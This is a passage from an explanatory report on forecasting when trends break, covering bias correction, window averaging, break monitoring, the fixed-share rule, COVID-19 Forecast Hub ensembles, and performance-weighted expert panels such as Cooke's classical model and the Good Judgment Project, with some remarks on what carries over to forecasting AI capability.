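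Castle and colleagues tested this on the UK economy. They fitted models to data up to 2007, then forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. For comparison, they forecast the unemployment rate one year ahead for 2009–2014. The table shows errors in percentage points. A negative mean error means growth was below the forecast.

| Method | GDP growth: mean error | GDP growth: root mean squared error | Unemployment: root mean squared error |
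|---|---|---|---|
| Model with several variables (vector autoregression) | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same model plus its latest error | −0.02 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Latest value repeated | −0.11 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal-weight pool of all methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

For GDP growth, the correction removed nearly all of the bias and almost halved the typical error. The best method was a simple model using only past growth, with its latest error added to the forecast. Its root mean squared error was 0.98. The pool ranked fifth of 13 methods. It was far better than the uncorrected models, but it still included their forecasts, which had all been too optimistic.

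For unemployment, the correction made forecasts worse. The long-run relation between unemployment, interest rates and growth had held through the recession, partly because the Bank of England cut rates so far, so there was no systematic error to remove and the correction added only noise. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, the fast-adapting methods were more accurate. Applying the correction all the time therefore protects against errors after a shift but makes forecasts less accurate in stable periods.

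### Short windows, averaged windows and discounting

Less drastic methods estimate the average from recent data instead of the latest value alone. A rolling window uses only the most recent n observations. Window averaging makes a forecast with each of many window lengths and averages the forecasts. Exponential discounting uses all the data but multiplies an observation's weight by a constant, such as 0.95, for each period of its age.

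A single formula covers all of these methods for a series that fluctuates randomly around an average. Suppose the average has moved by d standard deviations of the noise. Let P be the total weight that a method gives to observations from before the shift, and V the sum of its squared weights. In units of the noise variance, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

1 + d²P² + V.

The 1 is unavoidable noise in the next outcome, d²P² is squared bias, and V is the variance from estimating the average with limited data. A window of n observations has V = 1/n, so shortening the window raises V, but it also lowers P. The table applies the formula to 100 observations.

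| Method | No shift | Shift of 1, ten observations ago | Shift of 2, ten observations ago | Shift of 2, two observations ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 1.01 | 1.82 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Latest 20 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.05 | 4.29 |
| Latest 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.66 |
| Average of windows from 5 to 100 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 2.99 | 4.52 |
| Discounting by 5% a period | 1.03 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 4.28 |
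| Correction by the latest error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The window of 10 does best in the middle columns only because its length matches the time since the shift. A forecaster who doesn't know when the shift happened has to guess a length, and window averaging avoids that guess. Recent observations are in every window and old ones only in the longest, so each of the latest five gets a weight of 3.2% and the oldest gets 0.01%. Averaging removes less of the bias than a well-chosen window does, but it adds almost no error if there was no shift. Discounting works similarly but depends heavily on the rate. At 1% a period instead of 5%, its expected squared error in the second column would be 1.73 rather than 1.38.

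Pesaran and Pick's *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* proves that after a single shift in the average, the window-averaged forecast always has a smaller bias than the forecast from its longest window. Its variance can be higher, but its total error is lower for all but the smallest shifts. The paper also compares window averaging with estimating the date of the break and discarding earlier data. In simulations with 100 observations, window averaging had a lower error, by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance, when the shift was at most 0.75 standard deviations. Estimating the break date did better when the shift was a full standard deviation, because larger breaks are easier to locate.

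The gains were smaller in real data. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, window averaging's typical error was about 3% lower than the break-date method's, and the difference was statistically significant in eight series. But window averaging was only 0.2% more accurate than using all past data, and not significantly better in any series. Weekly returns are so noisy that shifts in their average hardly affect the forecast error.

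### Monitoring for a break before switching

A forecaster could instead keep the full-sample model until there is evidence of a break, and adapt only then. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, developed a procedure for this:

1. Each period, compute the model's forecast error, scale it by its expected size, and add it to a running total. Noise tends to cancel in the total, while errors of one sign accumulate.
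2. Declare a break when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary widens over time, so that repeating the test every period does not push the overall chance of a false alarm above the chosen level.
3. Wait for five more observations, then fit a second model to the data since the alarm.
4. Combine the two models, raising the new one's weight in equal steps over a fixed period, such as 20 or 60 observations. After that, use the new model alone.

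Until the alarm, the forecasts use the full sample, which keeps their variance low but leaves in all of the bias from the pre-break data. A lower boundary would trigger the alarm sooner but produce more false alarms, after each of which the forecaster would discard useful data and raise the variance.

Eklund and colleagues compared monitoring with methods that adapt continuously. In their simulations, the constant term of a simple model changed once, shortly after forecasting began. They also tested the methods on 94 UK and 97 US economic series. The figures below are each method's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by that of a model fitted to the full sample, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

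| Method | Simulation: no break | Simulation: small break (0 to 0.4) | Simulation: large break (0 to 1.6) | UK series, 2000–2008 | US series, 1975–1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 60 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Window averaging | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Discounting by 5% | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
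| Discounting by 10, 20 and 30%, averaged | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.22 |

Monitoring never made forecasts much worse, but it improved them little even when the break was large, because it had to detect the break and then collect new data before it could change the forecast. With a 40-period blending phase, its worst result on any UK series from 2000 to 2008 was an error 4% above the full-sample model's, whereas window averaging's error was 30% above that model's on one series. Monitoring may therefore still suit someone who mainly wants to avoid doing much worse than the full-sample model.

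No method was best in every setting. Fast discounting was the worst choice in most settings, but the best when a series had no dynamics of its own and its average shifted every few periods. Window averaging was the best all-round compromise for the UK series, 33 of which had a detectable break over the full period, compared with only six US series. From 1975 to 1986, window averaging was significantly worse than the full-sample model in 12 US series and significantly better in none. Whether to adapt at all therefore depends on how often breaks happen, which the forecaster has to judge beforehand.

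### The fixed-share rule

The remedies so far change how a single model uses its data. A pool can also adapt by moving weight toward forecasters who have recently done well. But a forecaster who was wrong for years under the old trend may have almost no weight left when the trend breaks in their favour. The fixed-share rule in *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) prevents this by redistributing a small part of the weight among the forecasters every period.

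Let forecaster i have weight wᵢ, with the n weights adding up to 1, and let Lᵢ be the forecaster's loss on the latest outcome, for example the squared error. The rule updates the weights in two steps:

vᵢ = wᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ) / (w₁e^(−ηL₁) + … + wₙe^(−ηLₙ)),

new wᵢ = (1 − α) vᵢ + α (1 − vᵢ) / (n − 1).

The first step shifts weight toward forecasters with lower loss, and η sets how strongly. The second step takes a share α of each forecaster's weight and divides it equally among the others. Setting α to zero gives ordinary performance weights based on the whole record.

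Take two forecasters, one who extends the old trend and one who expects faster growth, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.05. Under the old trend, the first has a squared error of 0 each quarter and the second has 4. The second forecaster's weight falls to about 0.057 and stays there, because the shared weight balances the losses. Then the trend breaks and the errors swap. In the first step, the old-trend forecaster's weight of 0.943 shrinks by a factor of e^(−2) = 0.135 to 0.128, while the other keeps 0.057. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.691 and 0.309. After sharing, the second forecaster has

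0.95 × 0.309 + 0.05 × 0.691 = 0.328.

The same errors in the next two quarters raise that weight to 0.75 and then 0.91. Without sharing, 20 quarters under the old trend would have reduced it from one half to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take 20 quarters under the new trend to return to one half. With sharing, the pool always keeps some weight on the wrong forecaster, but here that adds only about 0.013 to the pool's squared error in each quarter under the old trend.

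If the loss is the logarithmic score and η is 1, the share α is the assumed chance of a regime switch each period, and the weights are the probabilities that each forecaster's model is currently generating the data. Choosing α then means estimating how often regimes change. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune α automatically, with an added loss equal to that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses.

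Herbster and Warmuth proved a guarantee for their forecast-combining rule without making assumptions about how the data arise. They compared the rule with someone who knows in hindsight which of n forecasters to follow and when to switch. If that person switches k times over T periods, the rule's total extra loss is at most of order k log n + k log(T/k). This loss is small when averaged over hundreds of periods, but over five or ten it may exceed any possible gain.

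Like any reweighting, the rule does not remove errors that forecasters share. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, found that forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey tend to overstate or understate growth together. Their method separates this common error from the individual ones and lets the weights differ between regimes. It beat equal weights on the survey, but it covers only breaks that have already happened. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that when forecasters' relative accuracy is unstable, reacting quickly to recent results can do worse than changing the weights cautiously.

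### With only a few observations after the break

Castle and colleagues point out that forecasters with only one observation after a break cannot distinguish a shift from a measurement error, yet the two require opposite responses. If reported growth falls from 2% to 1% because the long-run average has dropped, the next forecast should be lower than the model's. If the statistical office later revises the 1% figure back to 2%, forecasters should have ignored it. The fixed-share rule cannot distinguish these cases either. In the example above, one bad data point would have raised the wrong forecaster's weight from 6% to 33%, although a normal quarter afterwards would have lowered it to 11%.

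Two observations are still too few to show whether to discard the old data, because the right choice depends on the size of the shift, and the estimate of that size has a standard error of about 0.7 noise standard deviations. If the true shift is half a standard deviation, a forecast from the two new observations alone has an expected squared error of 1.50, while one from all 100 observations has 1.25, even though 98 of them come from the old regime. If the true shift is two standard deviations, the expected squared errors are 1.50 and 4.85, respectively.

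Eklund and colleagues note that standard break tests typically set aside the last 5 to 15% of the sample, so with 25 years of quarterly data they cannot find a break in roughly the last one to four years. The same limitation applies to the much shorter records of AI capability. Modelling a break while it unfolds requires an assumption about its shape, and Castle and colleagues report that after a shift in the average this does little better than the simple corrections. Forecasting a break in advance requires information from outside the series. Castle and colleagues suggest tracking possible causes, such as new laws or wars, and fast-moving indicators, such as internet searches and prediction markets.

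## The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: pooled forecasts at the turn of each wave

COVID-19 came in waves, so its trend broke every few months. Weekly counts grew exponentially, peaked, fell, and then grew again with the next variant or season. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub pooled forecasts of these counts every week, and its archive shows how pooled forecasts performed across successive breaks. On average, the pooled forecasts of deaths were more accurate than any single model's, but the pooled forecasts of cases failed repeatedly when waves began or ended, which is when they would have been most useful.

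### How the hub worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the hub with a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022, more than 90 teams had submitted 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some models simulated how the virus spreads, while others extended statistical patterns in the counts. Every Monday the hub combined the latest submissions into one forecast for each state, covering the next four weeks, and the CDC published these forecasts.

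All teams used the same format, a list of quantiles. A forecast of deaths had 23 of them, and a forecast of cases had seven. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time. If an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

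Suppose a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and the true number is 30. The interval's score is its width plus 4 times the distance by which it missed, or 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The weighted interval score (WIS) is a weighted average of these scores over all of a forecast's intervals. It approximates the CRPS, and lower scores are better. The hub's researchers usually report a relative WIS, which compares a model with a baseline that repeats last week's count and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

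### From the mean to the median

At first the hub averaged the teams' quantiles with equal weights. In late July 2020 it switched to the median of the teams' values at each quantile level, because a few extreme forecasts kept distorting the mean. In *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (2020), Brooks, Ray and colleagues compared the two methods on forecasts of deaths. The median did better than the equal-weight mean for nearly every date and forecast length, and about as well as a mean with fitted weights.

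Fitted weights don't protect an ensemble when a previously reliable model fails. In February 2021 Ohio reported a large batch of older deaths, and about a third of that week's forecasts then predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*). The median forecast stayed reasonable, but a mean with fitted weights did not, even though it gave those models little weight. A separate European hub also replaced its mean with a median in July 2021, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*.

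But the switch made calibration worse for cases, because the median's quantiles tended to be lower than the mean's and the pooled case forecasts were already too low on the whole.

### Deaths: a small lead over the best model

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the hub's pool with the baseline and 26 other models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The pool had the lowest relative WIS, at 0.61. The two best single models scored 0.63 and 0.64, but nine of the 26 did not beat the baseline. The pool's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time.

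The pooled forecast's main advantage was consistency. It was the only model that ranked in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, yet it ranked first less often than any other model. This is expected of a median, which always lies in the middle of the forecasts it combines. Every model was the best on some outcomes, and the most accurate models changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, so nobody could have matched the pooled forecast by picking one model early on.

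Across teams, forecast error was about 76% larger at four weeks ahead than at one. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The baseline's accuracy fell even faster. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who helped run the hub, found that the pool's relative WIS for deaths improved from 0.67 at one week to 0.53 at four.

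Even for deaths, the models generally predicted too low while a wave was rising and too high while it was falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the pool's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. They chose these waves afterwards, and they warn that scoring only turning points can reward a model that always predicts dramatic changes.

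### When weighting by recent accuracy worked

The hub had far more data for estimating performance weights than any economic survey. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether such weights could beat the plain median. Each week they took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model m the weight

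wₘ = e^(−θsₘ) / (e^(−θs₁) + … + e^(−θs₁₀)),

where sₘ is its relative WIS in that window. They chose θ each week to minimize the pool's own WIS over the same window, using only the data available at the time. With θ = 0 all ten models count equally. If nine models have a relative WIS of 1 and the tenth has 0.5, the tenth gets 45% of the weight at θ = 4 and 86% at θ = 8. The pool was then a weighted median, so a model with more than half the weight effectively determined it alone.

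Ray and colleagues settled on this method in May 2021 and then tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. The table compares its average score with that of the plain median.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, while developing the method (July 2020 to April 2021) | Weights better | Weights better |
| US, new forecasts (May 2021 to March 2022) | Weights better | Weights worse |
| Europe, new forecasts (May 2021 to March 2022) | Weights worse | Weights worse |

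For US deaths, a few models were consistently good, and the weighted pool beat the plain median in nearly every week. The hub made the weighted pool its official forecast of deaths in November 2021. In Europe, about half the teams covered only a few countries, so pooling only the ten best models left many countries with only a few forecasts.

For US cases, one model, LNQ-ens1, was reliably accurate until its team stopped submitting in June 2021. The weight then moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. Because the weights were based on performance over the previous 12 weeks, its weight rose just as its accuracy collapsed. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the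 Omicron wave of January 2022.

Training the weights on a shorter period would probably not have fixed this, because recent accuracy gave little guidance on which case model to trust next. Ray and colleagues calculated the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight, and these were only weakly related from one week to the next.

Weighting by average accuracy also tends to select models that extend the current trend, because most weeks are not turning points and these models are right in most weeks. Ray and colleagues (2021) had already noticed this in an earlier version of the weights. In a January 2021 forecast for Oklahoma, two models held about 80% of the weight, and the weighted pool overshot the peak. The later study examined forecasts made just before 159 state-level peaks in cases. The weighted pool was more accurate than the plain median for the peak week but had much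 larger errors in the weeks after it. At 146 peaks in deaths, weighting did not make the overshoot worse.

When Ray and colleagues reran the pooled case forecasts with each model's weight capped at 20% or 30%, the average score improved greatly, mostly because of gains in a few weeks near peaks. They found these caps in hindsight, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The hub adopted the 30% cap in January 2022.

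In the latest test, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied similar weights, with the 30% limit, to three seasons of forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions. The figures are WIS for the national total, divided by the plain median's WIS.

| Weighted pool | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
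| Median, weights from the last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Median, weights from the last 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Mean, weights from the last 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean, weights from the last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A weighted pool did best in every season, but which one kept changing. The six-week median looked dependable for two seasons, then lost in the third, which had several peaks and rapid changes. The two-week mean went from more than twice the plain median's error to the best result in the table. At the state level, both two-week pools beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 2 to 13%. The state-level weights used about 50 series instead of one, which may be why two weeks of data were enough. Frutos and colleagues still suggest that the plain median may be the best choice until one weighted method wins more consistently.

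### Why the pool missed the turns in cases

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The pool was again among the most accurate, but only seven models, including the pool, beat the baseline at the state level. While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. In November 2020, this was true of the pool's forecasts even one week ahead.

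Lopez and colleagues divided the period into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. Teams usually predicted too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling ones. Forecasts that gave at least a 75% chance of an increase were most common for peak weeks, when growth was about to end. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams in both rising and falling phases because its intervals were wider.

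The models shared these errors, so pooling could not remove them. Ray and colleagues found that at the start of new waves, no more than two models correctly predicted the growth in cases. If two of 20 models predict a surge, the median forecast comes from the other 18, and its prediction interval is about as wide as theirs. Giving the correct models more weight would have required knowing beforehand that they were right, and their forecasts looked much like earlier predictions of exponential growth that had been false alarms.

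The models missed the same turns largely because they lacked the same information. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so changes in reported cases can give death forecasts advance warning. Cases have no comparable leading indicator. Reich and colleagues report that digital surveillance signals improved case forecasts modestly, but mainly in stable periods, and that the benefit often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

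Averages over the whole period partly concealed the problem, because the misses came in long runs during the waves. By September 2021, the pool's 95% intervals for cases had contained about 90% of outcomes at one week ahead and just under 80% at three and four weeks. Reich and colleagues adopted an informal rule that a forecast was not reliable enough to publish if its 95% intervals had contained less than half the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. That September, the hub stopped including case forecasts beyond one week in its official pool. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set it posted, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

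### Averaging quantiles or probabilities when a turn is in doubt

The hub combined its members' forecasts by quantile. Its pooled forecast would have been wider at the turn of each wave if it had averaged their probabilities instead, because disagreement among members widens an average of probabilities but generally doesn't widen a combination of quantiles.

In this hypothetical example, 20 models forecast a state's weekly cases, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1,500. Some centre on 10,000 cases, meaning no new wave, and the rest on 20,000. The table gives the pooled 95% interval.

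| Pool | 2 of 20 models predict a wave | 10 of 20 models predict a wave |
|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 7,060 to 12,940 | 12,060 to 17,940 |
| Mean of quantiles | 8,060 to 13,940 | 12,060 to 17,940 |
| Mean of probabilities | 7,130 to 21,010 | 7,530 to 22,470 |

When two models predict a wave, only the mean of probabilities gives an interval that includes 20,000. When the models split evenly, each of the two quantile methods gives an interval that contains neither 10,000 nor 20,000, so it will probably miss the actual outcome, whichever group of models is right.

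The wider interval scores worse when no wave comes. In the two-model case, if the outcome is 10,000, the CRPS is 483 cases for the mean of probabilities and 350 for the median. If the outcome is 20,000, the scores are about 7,530 and 9,150. The mean of probabilities is therefore the better choice if such a minority is right more than about one time in 13.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, suggest choosing the method according to what the disagreement between forecasts means. Averaging quantiles treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one distribution, so their differences are errors to cancel. Averaging probabilities treats each forecast as a possible future, which fits a dispute about whether a wave has begun. They also note that taking the median of probabilities usually gives the same result as taking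 the median of quantiles, so a forecaster who wants to keep a minority's warning has to use a mean.

Ray and colleagues say that averaging probabilities might improve the hub's calibration, but explain why it would be risky. Averaging is vulnerable to faulty forecasts such as those for Ohio, which would have raised the upper end of the interval enormously. Screening out extreme forecasts first might also remove the few that correctly predicted exponential growth. With forecasts for every state arriving each week, the median was a reasonable protection against errors nobody had time to check. Someone pooling 20 forecasts of a single AI milestone can read the reasoning behind each one, correct obvious mistakes, and then average the probabilities.

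### What carries over to AI forecasting

The hub provided much more feedback for learning weights than AI forecasting does. A 12-week window contains 600 weekly outcomes across 50 states, although these are far from independent because states' epidemics rise and fall together. The hub could score a forecast within one to four weeks, whereas a forecast that an AI milestone will arrive in 2030 may go unscored for years. There are also only a few long series of AI capability. If performance weights failed for COVID-19 cases despite so much feedback, there is little reason to expect weights based on a handful of resolved AI questions to identify who will be right about the next break.

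Breaks in the COVID-19 data also recurred. Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the phase of the epidemic, so that a model good at predicting rises would count for more during a rise. Setting those weights requires tracking the same models' accuracy through several waves. AI capability trends have had few clear breaks, and the forecasters and their methods have changed from one break to the next.

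Every epidemic wave peaks, often within a few months, so a model that extends rapid growth soon becomes badly wrong. Faster AI progress need not follow that pattern, so the hub's overshoots at peaks are weaker evidence about AI than its failures at the start of waves, when most models extended a trend that had already changed. The results for deaths suggest looking for a data series that changes before the one being forecast, as cases did before deaths, and giving more weight to forecasters who use it.

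## Expert panels and the Good Judgment tournament: weighting people by past accuracy

Forecasts of distant AI milestones can't be scored soon, but the experts who make them can be weighted by their accuracy on other questions, in two ways. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, developed a method in the 1980s that gives experts a short test in their own field and weights them by the result. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, weighted thousands of volunteers by their accuracy on earlier questions about world events. In both cases, performance weights usually beat equal weights, though most studies of economic surveys have not found this. However, both methods measured skill under the conditions of the test, and a trend break can change which people forecast well.

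### How Cooke's classical model sets the weights

Analysts use Cooke's method, the classical model, where data are scarce, for example to estimate volcanic hazards or the melting of ice sheets. They write about ten test questions whose answers the experts don't know. For each one, every expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the remaining steps:

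1. Sort the true answers. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true answers that fell in each range.
2. Compute the calibration score. The mismatch between s and p is T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a T at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
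3. Compute the information score, which rewards narrow forecasts. For each question, take the interval that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and add 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that the expert's range k takes up, the score is p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄), averaged over the questions.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the weight, but set it to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the pool itself the highest product of the two scores.
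5. Rescale the weights to add up to one, and use them in a linear pool.

TU Delft's online course page *The calibration score of the DM (2)* works through five questions with three fictional experts. The table adds the count of true answers in each range and the value of T.

| Expert | True answers in ranges 1 to 4 | T | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 23.2 | 0.00004 | 1.42 | 0.0001 |
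| B | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.57 |

For B, T is 10 × [0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] = 1.8. Expert A was confident and missed every time. The example has no cut-off, but even a very low one would remove A. C was less well calibrated than B but gets more weight because C's intervals were much narrower.

On the fourth question, the true answer was 47, and the experts' medians were 5, 35 and 44. The weighted pool's median was 42.8 and the equal-weight pool's was 34.3. The weighted pool was closer on all five questions, but its weights had been calculated from the answers to those same questions.

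Five questions are also too few to measure skill reliably. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compared a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% with ten.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Early evaluations had the same flaw as the fictional example. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers judged the results with Cooke's own score, on the same questions used to set the weights. A fairer test needs new outcomes, but the outcomes experts are consulted about may not be known for decades. Researchers therefore hold back some of the test questions, compute the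 weights from the rest, and score the pooled forecast on the ones they held back.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on new questions by holding back one question at a time in 14 studies. They beat equal weights in nine, and luck alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in five. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same procedure. The performance-weighted pool scored considerably worse on the held-back questions and no longer clearly beat the equally weighted pool. Both pools still beat the best single expert.

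Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin, and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the pooled forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. The same happens with every toss, because removing an outcome adds weight to the expert who gave it the lower probability.

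This example starts from an exact tie, where the effect is strongest. Averaged over all possible results of ten random tosses, the procedure correctly estimates the mean logarithmic score of a pool trained on nine tosses. Cooke's objection is stronger against his own calibration score, which is computed from a whole set of answers at once and can change greatly when one answer is missing. In one study with 23 test questions, an expert's weight could range from 0.41 to 1 depending on which question was removed.

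Later tests held back larger groups of questions. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every split of the questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, preferred splits that use 80% of the questions to set the weights, because smaller sets gave unstable weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended that test to 49 studies, including the earlier 33. The last column gives the geometric mean, over the studies, of the weighted pool's score (calibration times information) divided by the equal-weight pool's score.

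| Test | Studies | Performance weights won | Score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

These results are unlikely to be luck, because the chance of at least 26 wins in 33 studies would be 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. But the advantage was much smaller than on the questions used to set the weights, where the ratio for the same 33 studies was 3.36. Cooke also helped run two of the three tests, and all three use his score.

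That score matters because the weighted pool's advantage came entirely from its narrower forecasts. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, its average calibration score was 0.43, below the equal-weight pool's 0.54, but its information score was high enough to outweigh the difference. An analyst who fears a trend break may reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool's wider forecasts.

Performance weighting also improved point forecasts only modestly. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median. Equal weights therefore gave errors about 13% larger than performance weights did, so most of the improvement came from asking for whole distributions and pooling them. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples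 had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200. A few experts can be wrong by enormous factors, and *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that averages of such fat-tailed errors may not converge.

### When differences between experts are large enough to use

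Performance weights did best when the panel included at least one good expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the weighted pool scored 2.1 times as high as the equal-weight pool, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, all eight experts did poorly, and weights based on one or two questions usually did worse than equal weights. An expert could score well on those questions by luck, receive most of the weight, and then do badly on the rest.

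Performance weights do better on expert panels than in economic surveys partly because professional economic forecasters differ much less from one another than panel experts do. Within a typical panel, the best and worst calibration scores differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so even ten questions can identify the worst experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found the same pattern in panels of language models: equal weights were competitive when every model was strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

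*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), an earlier version of Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's study, tested whether the differences in skill between experts were real. For each panel, they made 1,000 shuffled versions by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the panel's members. The original panel's average calibration score exceeded those of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if scores differed only by luck.

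Luck on individual questions therefore cannot explain the differences, but a bet on something that affects all the questions could. If every test question is about growth, and growth turns out unexpectedly high, the panel's optimist will do well on all of them. Shuffling the answers would remove that streak, so the optimist's single correct bet would look like lasting skill in the test.

### How the Good Judgment Project weighted forecasters

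The Good Judgment Project had many more questions from which to measure skill. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, had reported in a 2005 book that regional specialists did little better than random guessing at predicting events in their region, according to a review by IFP, a US think tank. The project instead recruited volunteers, who gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office before a certain date. They could revise their forecasts daily until the question closed, which for most questions was within a year. After each season, the project put the most accurate 2% into teams of superforecasters. As Colson and Cooke observe, this in effect gave the other 98% a weight of zero.

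The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which Cooke rejects as a basis for weights. In his example, two forecasters each predict rain with ten different probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and use each one on 100 days. For the first, rain falls exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it rains on every day with a forecast above 50% and on no others. The second is badly calibrated but has the better average Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168. Cooke considers this a defect, although anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster. For probabilities of single events, the main task is to separate likely from unlikely outcomes, and whoever combines the forecasts can correct the calibration afterwards.

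Each day, the project pooled everyone's latest forecasts with weights of roughly this form:

weight = recency × (past accuracy)^γ × (frequency of updating)^δ.

Recency falls as a forecast ages, and the project tuned γ and δ on questions that had already closed. Frequent updating shows effort, and it can be used to identify good forecasters before many of their questions have closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

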